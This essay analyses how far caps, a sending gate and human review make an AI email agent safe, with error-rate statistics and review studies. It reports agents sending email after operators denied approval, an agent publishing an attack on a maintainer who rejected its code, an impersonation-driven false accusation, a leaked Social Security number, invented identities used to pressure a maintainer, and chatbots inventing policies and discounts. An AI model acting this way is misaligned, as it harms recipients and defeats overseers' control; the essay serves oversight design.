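Nylas records each evaluation in an audit log. An entry includes the sender, all the recipients, whether the message was new or a reply, which rules matched and what Nylas did. A separate marker shows when Nylas blocked a message because of a failure in its own systems. An employee can use the log to find out why a customer never got an answer, without relying on the agent's explanation. But the documented entries don't include the message text, so the employee can't use them to find false claims.

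### The agent must have no other way to send

All of these guarantees hold only if the agent has no other way to send messages, because the gate limits only the messages that pass through it. A cap of 40 a day in the gate does little to limit sending if the agent can also reach a mailbox directly. The AI Village's approval tool had this weakness, since agents could still send email after the operators had denied a request.

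*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) assumes that the agent may attempt anything and places the monitor outside it. For email, this means that the gate alone holds the passwords and keys for the sending service, and the agent can only propose messages. Any other tool that can cause a message to reach an outsider, even one the operator provided for a different purpose, also needs to go through the gate or be removed.

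Zhang's tests give some idea of how much the position of the check matters. In 33 scripted tasks, the full system allowed none of the forbidden effects and wrongly refused none of the permitted ones. A simpler version, which asked for confirmation in a wrapper around the agent's tools but didn't check again where the action takes effect, allowed 20 forbidden effects. Zhang designed both the tasks and this deliberately basic comparison, so the gap would probably be smaller against a well-built wrapper.

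The firm can test this condition by comparing the gate's log each day with the sending service's record of what it sent. If a message appears only in the service's record, it didn't go through the gate, and the firm should stop the agent until someone has found out where the message came from. This comparison covers only the firm's accounts with that service, so the firm still needs an inventory of the agent's tools.

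The limits work only if the agent can't change the caps, the allowed list, the customer records, the breaker, the log or the gate's own code. This is easy to overlook when the same agent helps maintain the firm's software. With a hosted service, the limits depend on who holds the key. Nylas (2026) lets customers create, change and delete policies, rules and lists through its programming interface, using a key that belongs to the customer's whole application. Muhammad describes the rules as out of reach of the agent's code, which is true only as long as that code can't use the key.

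The agent may gain new tools over time or write its own. Zhang's central principle is that such an agent may change what it can ask for, but not what it has permission to do. So an operator who gives the firm's agent a calendar or a better model shouldn't have to change the gate, unless the new tool can also send messages.

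## Does the envelope justify sending without review?

An operator who lets an agent send 40 messages a day unread probably has an argument like this in mind:

1. Every message passes the checks.
2. Bad messages are rare among those to people on the allowed list.
3. Each bad message does little harm.
4. The caps limit how many there can be.
5. The expected harm is therefore small enough to do without review.

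The simplest version needs only the caps and a limit on harm. If the agent sends at most $N$ messages and none can do more than $h_{\max}$ of harm, the total harm $H$ satisfies

$$H \le N \times h_{\max}$$

This bound holds even if every message is bad. If the worst possible email wastes two minutes of someone's time, 40 of them waste 80 minutes. But if the worst possible email can cost someone their home, the bound is 40 homes a day, which no operator could accept. The operator then has to rely on bad messages being rare and estimate the expected harm instead:

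$$E[H] = N \sum_k p_k h_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of messages with a fault of type $k$, such as a false claim, and $h_k$ is the average harm such a fault causes.

The gate can guarantee that every message sent has passed the checks, as long as the agent has no other way to send. But none of the checks tests whether the text is true, so an email can pass them all and still offer a discount that doesn't exist.

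### What a clean record shows

Suppose an employee reads 50 of the agent's messages and finds nothing wrong. If a share $p$ of all its messages is bad, and each is bad independently of the others, the chance of 50 good ones in a row is $(1-p)^{50}$. The highest error rate that $n$ clean messages leave open, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 50 messages, this is 5.8%. At 40 messages a day, the agent could be sending 2.3 bad ones every day.

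| Clean messages | Days to collect them | Highest error rate still possible | Bad messages at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1¼ | 5.8% | 2.3 a day |
| 300 | 7½ | 1.0% | 2 every 5 days |
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.3% | 1 every 8 days |
| 3,000 | 75 | 0.1% | 1 every 25 days |

The true rate may be much lower, but the operator can't know that from the record. If the employee finds one bad message, the operator needs about 4,700 messages instead of 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%.

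These figures also hold only if the employee notices every bad message. If the employee catches only a share $c$ of them, the error rate could be about $1/c$ times as high. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that catch rate, the error rate could be as high as 43% after 50 approvals in a row. After 50 or more prompts, the testers caught 5%. At that rate, 50 approvals would not rule out any error rate, because an agent that wrote only bad messages would still get 50 approvals in a row about 8% of the time.

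Emails differ from commands, so the firm should measure how often its own reviewer catches faults. It can add drafts with known faults to the review queue and have the gate discard them even if the reviewer approves them. If the reviewer catches 16 of 20, then 50 approvals are still consistent with an error rate as high as about 7.3%. Twenty drafts give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, but that is better than assuming it is 100%.

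Messages from one template aren't independent. If the template contains the wrong price, all 50 messages contain it, so 50 correct messages are little evidence that the next template will be correct.

Past approvals stop being evidence when the process that produced the messages changes. A new model can make different mistakes with the same instructions. A new type of lead can also lead to new mistakes, because the firm may know much less about someone who attended an event than about someone who filled in a form, and the agent may invent the missing details. Even an unchanged agent can start quoting old prices if the firm raises them and nobody updates the record. After any such change, the firm should restart the count for the affected messages. Where the model's developer allows it, the firm should also fix the model version, so that it chooses when the model changes.

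A clean record is even weaker evidence about deliberate attacks. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents with email accounts misbehave. Several tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed before one succeeded. The firm's 3,000 clean messages would come from ordinary customers, who wouldn't keep trying different approaches as an attacker would.

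### How much harm one message can do

Most bad messages do little harm. If the firm's agent gives the wrong time for a demonstration, someone misses a call and books another. But single messages from automated systems have done serious damage in documented cases, and most of those messages would have passed the firm's five checks.

An accusation can reach many people quickly. In one test that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash, made up an emergency in which a named person was trying to harm the owner, and told Ash to spread the word. Ash emailed its entire contact list, and recipients started asking about the message within minutes.

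In the best-known case outside a laboratory, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent then researched Shambaugh's background and published a blog post attacking his character. Shambaugh's own account, AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), describes the agent's ownership as unknown, so it was unclear who could be held responsible for the post.

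An email to a single recipient can leak confidential information. Fortune (2024) reports that the transcription service Otter.ai recorded a video call between the engineer Alex Bilzerian and a venture capital firm. The service then automatically emailed the transcript to Bilzerian, a real participant, at the right address. The transcript included hours of conversation after he had left, in which the investors discussed their firm's "strategic failures and cooked metrics". They apologised, but he called off the deal.

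It's difficult to prevent leaks by telling an agent what to keep secret. Shapira and colleagues planted an email containing a Social Security number in an agent's mailbox. The agent refused when someone asked for the number, but when the same person asked for the whole email, it sent the text with the number still in it. Keeping such information out of the agent's reach would be safer.

A promise can harm the recipient if the operator refuses to honour it. Landymore (2026), in *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman*, reports that Laura Mack, a tenant in North Carolina, owed $4,000 in rent and received an email from the leasing office agreeing that she could pay on 30 November. An AI agent had written the email, which was not labelled as AI-written, and the landlord says they had not known about it. The landlord evicted her anyway, and she has gone to court to reverse the eviction.

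A promise can also cost the operator money. Barry Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable because it owed the customer a duty of care. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article, cites a Reddit post about a British business whose AI chat assistant made up an 80% discount for a customer, who then placed an order worth more than £8,000.

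False explanations can spread beyond the person who receives them. In 2025 a user of the coding tool Cursor asked why it kept logging people out, and "Sam" from customer support replied by email that this was expected under a new policy. Sam was a bot, and the policy did not exist. The user posted about it online, and a wave of customers cancelled, according to a later Fortune article.

Agents can also deceive people in a more sustained way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that invented several online identities during a cybersecurity test and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. The institute had given the agent open internet access and switched off some of its safeguards.

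Mack and the Cursor user had both written first, and Bilzerian had been on the call. The firm's allowed list protects people from messages they didn't invite, but a false answer can do the most damage to someone who asked a question and trusts the reply.

Rare but serious faults can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose one message in 100 annoys someone, at a cost of $5, and one in 10,000 contains a false promise that costs someone $50,000. The annoyance adds 5 cents to the expected harm of each message, and the false promises add $5. An agent sending 40 messages a day would make such a promise about every 250 days. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 messages without a false promise, which would take more than two years. An agent that made one false promise in 10,000 messages would make about three over that many messages.

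The firm would do better to limit what a message can contain than to try to prove that serious faults are rare. It can add a sixth condition to the gate, that the text comes from an approved template and the gate fills the blanks from the customer's record:

$$\text{send}(m,t) = L(m) \land R(m,t) \land C(m,t) \land B(t) \land D(m) \land T(m)$$

Here $T$ is the template. The agent chooses the template and which of the free times to offer. It can still choose wrongly, but it can't accuse anyone or invent a policy. The worst outcome is then roughly 40 missed appointments a day, which makes the bound useful. The agent can no longer answer unusual questions in its own words, so those have to wait for an employee.

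*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a general version of this arrangement. A program blocks some actions unconditionally, approves low-risk ones automatically, and sends the rest to a person, based on how reversible each action is and how much damage a mistake would do. Nobody can recall a delivered email, so the program can sort messages only by the damage they might do. Coarse categories block safe messages, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain.

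### When every sender stays within its caps

The caps limit what the firm sends, but not what a recipient gets from everyone else. If 300 operators each allow one message per person per week, a popular target can receive about 43 a day without any operator exceeding its cap. iLands could have counted its own agents' messages, but separate operators have no shared count.

Matplotlib's volunteers had a similar problem before the attack on Shambaugh. PC Gamer reports that they faced a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code. People had copied some of it from chatbots, and some came directly from agents. A limit on each contributor would have done little to help the volunteers, who had to read the code from all of them.

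The harm from each message also depends on how many others arrive. One well-written pitch may take 20 seconds to read and decline. By the 43rd of the day, the recipient may have stopped reading mail from strangers, which also hurts a student who writes with a genuine question. An operator that imagines its email as the only one in the inbox will underestimate the harm.

This is mainly a problem with cold contact. Someone who asks three software firms for a demonstration will hear from three firms, and can hear from fewer by asking fewer. The allowed list thus lets recipients control how many senders contact them, which the caps can't do.

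Even for a single sender, a daily cap doesn't limit the total number of messages sent over time, so limiting harm also depends on someone reading enough of them to notice a fault.

### Willison's objection

The AI Village team had written about the errors in its agents' emails to charities and journalists. Willison responded that this "completely misses the point", because agents will obviously make mistakes. He objected to the project letting them send unsolicited email to real people without human review. He argued that contacting a stranger and taking up their time "needs to remain a uniquely human decision, driven by human judgement".

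If Willison is right, a low error rate can't justify sending to strangers. No one has pointed out an error in the thank-you note to Rob Pike, and it would have been just as objectionable if the agents had already sent 3,000 accurate emails.

Binksmith replied for the project that the emails had probably wasted very little time, but that people had reacted more negatively than the team predicted. Both may be true, since a thank-you note takes less than a minute to read and delete, and Pike wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry. An operator who measures harm only by the time wasted will miss most of what people objected to.

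The operator also should not decide alone that the expected harm is small enough, because it saves the cost of reviewing while strangers who had no part in the decision bear most of the harm. This objection is weaker for people who asked for a demonstration, since they wanted an answer and can tell the firm to stop.

One could reply to Willison that an operator who approves a rule has also made a human decision. This is convincing for a rule such as "answer people who write to us", where the recipient has chosen to be in contact. It is less convincing for "thank people who have done good work", because nobody at the AI Village had considered whether Pike would want such an email. But companies have sent mass mailings for decades without considering each recipient, and many people resent those too.

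Willison's rule also does little if the reviewer doesn't think about the recipient. An employee who approves 40 emails to strangers in five minutes hasn't really decided whether each one should be sent. The AI Village's later approval tool was stricter, since the operators had to judge whether a message would be valuable to its recipient. That takes time, and an operator who takes the requirement seriously will probably contact far fewer strangers.

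### How well people review

The usual objection to requiring human approval is that people get worse at reviewing as the number of requests grows. The best evidence comes from coding agents. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence, because even early in a session they caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

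Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users generally chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their work may explain some of the gap.

Reviewers often can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

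An email is easier to judge than a command because the reviewer can read exactly what the recipient will read. Some evidence suggests that people judge actions better when they understand them. Participants in Yan's simulation, who had to approve every action from a plain-language description, blocked about 60% of the agent's overreach. Only 7 of 34 let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 of 34 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for a call. They seem to have blocked what looked risky and approved what looked helpful. An unnecessary but friendly email would probably look helpful too.

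*For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots needed to edit nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them. These reviewers were experts who knew what a correct note looked like, and they expected errors because errors were common. If only one in 100 of the firm's emails is bad, an employee will read good ones for days at a time and may well stop looking for errors.

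Careful review is also slow. In simulations that *For the record* covers, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that pace, reviewing the firm's 40 daily messages would take three hours, compared with a little over five minutes at the pace of Yan's participants. Emails are usually shorter than clinical notes, so the real figure is probably between the two. But an operator who budgets five minutes a day for review shouldn't expect the clinicians' results.

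People may also review better when they make fewer and larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people do read the plans, although plans may also deserve more objections than commands. The firm could have an employee carefully review and approve each new template and lead source, instead of approving 40 copies of the resulting message.

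### Widening autonomy in stages

An operator can phase out review gradually. It can start by reviewing every message, collect evidence of the agent's reliability, and let the agent send one kind of message without review once that evidence is good enough. If the agent turns out to be unreliable, few people will have received its unreviewed messages.

Anthropic released auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, in stages. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a research preview for one type of plan. It became available to all users in July and the default for several plans in August, after the company had run the experiment with paid testers and had outside firms attack the system. Anthropic still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

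That evidence came from tests designed to find failures. An operator might prefer to use the approvals it already has, for example by letting the agent send a type of message without review after 50 approvals in a row. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A rule that counts approvals could therefore give an agent more autonomy because its reviewer was tired.

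Convenience can also widen an agent's permissions without any evidence at all. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. An operator can guard against this by writing down the evidence it will require before it starts. For the example firm, a reasonable plan might be:

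- An employee reads every message of one type and records every correction.
- After 300 clean messages, with some planted faults to measure the employee's attention, the agent may send that type without review.
- The employee then reads five messages a day, chosen at random.
- A serious fault, a new model or a new template puts that type back under full review.

After 300 reviewed messages, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or slightly higher after correcting for missed faults. That may be acceptable for appointment times but is far too high for promises about money. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires 3,000 reviewed messages, which would take 75 days under full review but 600 days if only five messages a day were reviewed. An operator who needs strong evidence should therefore collect it before reducing review.

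Returning to full review is the easiest step to neglect, because nothing visible goes wrong when someone skips it. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it admits in its report that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

### Full review, samples or first contacts

The firm sends 40 messages a day, of which about 13 are first contacts and the rest are follow-ups. Suppose 1% of the messages are bad, which makes 12 in 30 days. An employee takes two minutes to read a message carefully and catches 80% of the bad ones.

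| What the employee reads | Time per day | Bad messages that go out in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every message, before sending | 80 minutes | 2.4 |
| First contacts only, before sending | 27 minutes | 8.8 |
| Five random messages, after sending | 10 minutes | 12, unless the sample reveals a fault in time |
| Nothing | None | 12 |

Full review works best only if the employee stays attentive. If the catch rate falls to 13.6%, 10.4 bad messages go out in 30 days, which is more than if the employee carefully read only the first contacts.

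Having a person review only the first message to each recipient suits an operator who writes to strangers. It largely meets Willison's objection, because a person decides whether to contact each stranger and may have few enough cases to consider each one properly. It wouldn't have helped Mack or the Cursor user, because the harmful messages they received were replies. For a firm that writes only to people who asked, the first message to each person is among the safest it sends.

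Sampling sent messages can't protect the people who received them, or anyone messaged earlier, and it is slow to find rare faults. It is mainly useful for detecting persistent faults, such as a wrong price in a template, and for keeping the estimated error rate up to date. It should therefore be used alongside the other methods.

An operator can also choose what to review based on who will receive it or what it could do. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who lets Claude Code work without approvals on all of his own code. When Claude Code reviews someone else's code for him, he switches back to interactive mode and reads each review himself, so his attention goes to the work that affects other people.

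All of the firm's emails affect other people, so it has to sort them by content. It could let the agent send templates to people who asked for a demonstration, and require approval for anything the agent writes in its own words or sends to a stranger. Filtering for words such as "discount" or "contract" would work less well, because Mack's extension contained neither. A second model could also check each draft against the customer's record before the employee reads it, although the 89% that Anthropic's check achieved on commands may not carry over to emails.

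If 10 of the 40 daily messages need the agent's own words, an employee can read them in 20 minutes and a sample of the rest in another 10. Someone who asks on Friday evening for a demonstration then gets a choice of times straight away, while someone who asks for a discount waits until Monday for a reply.
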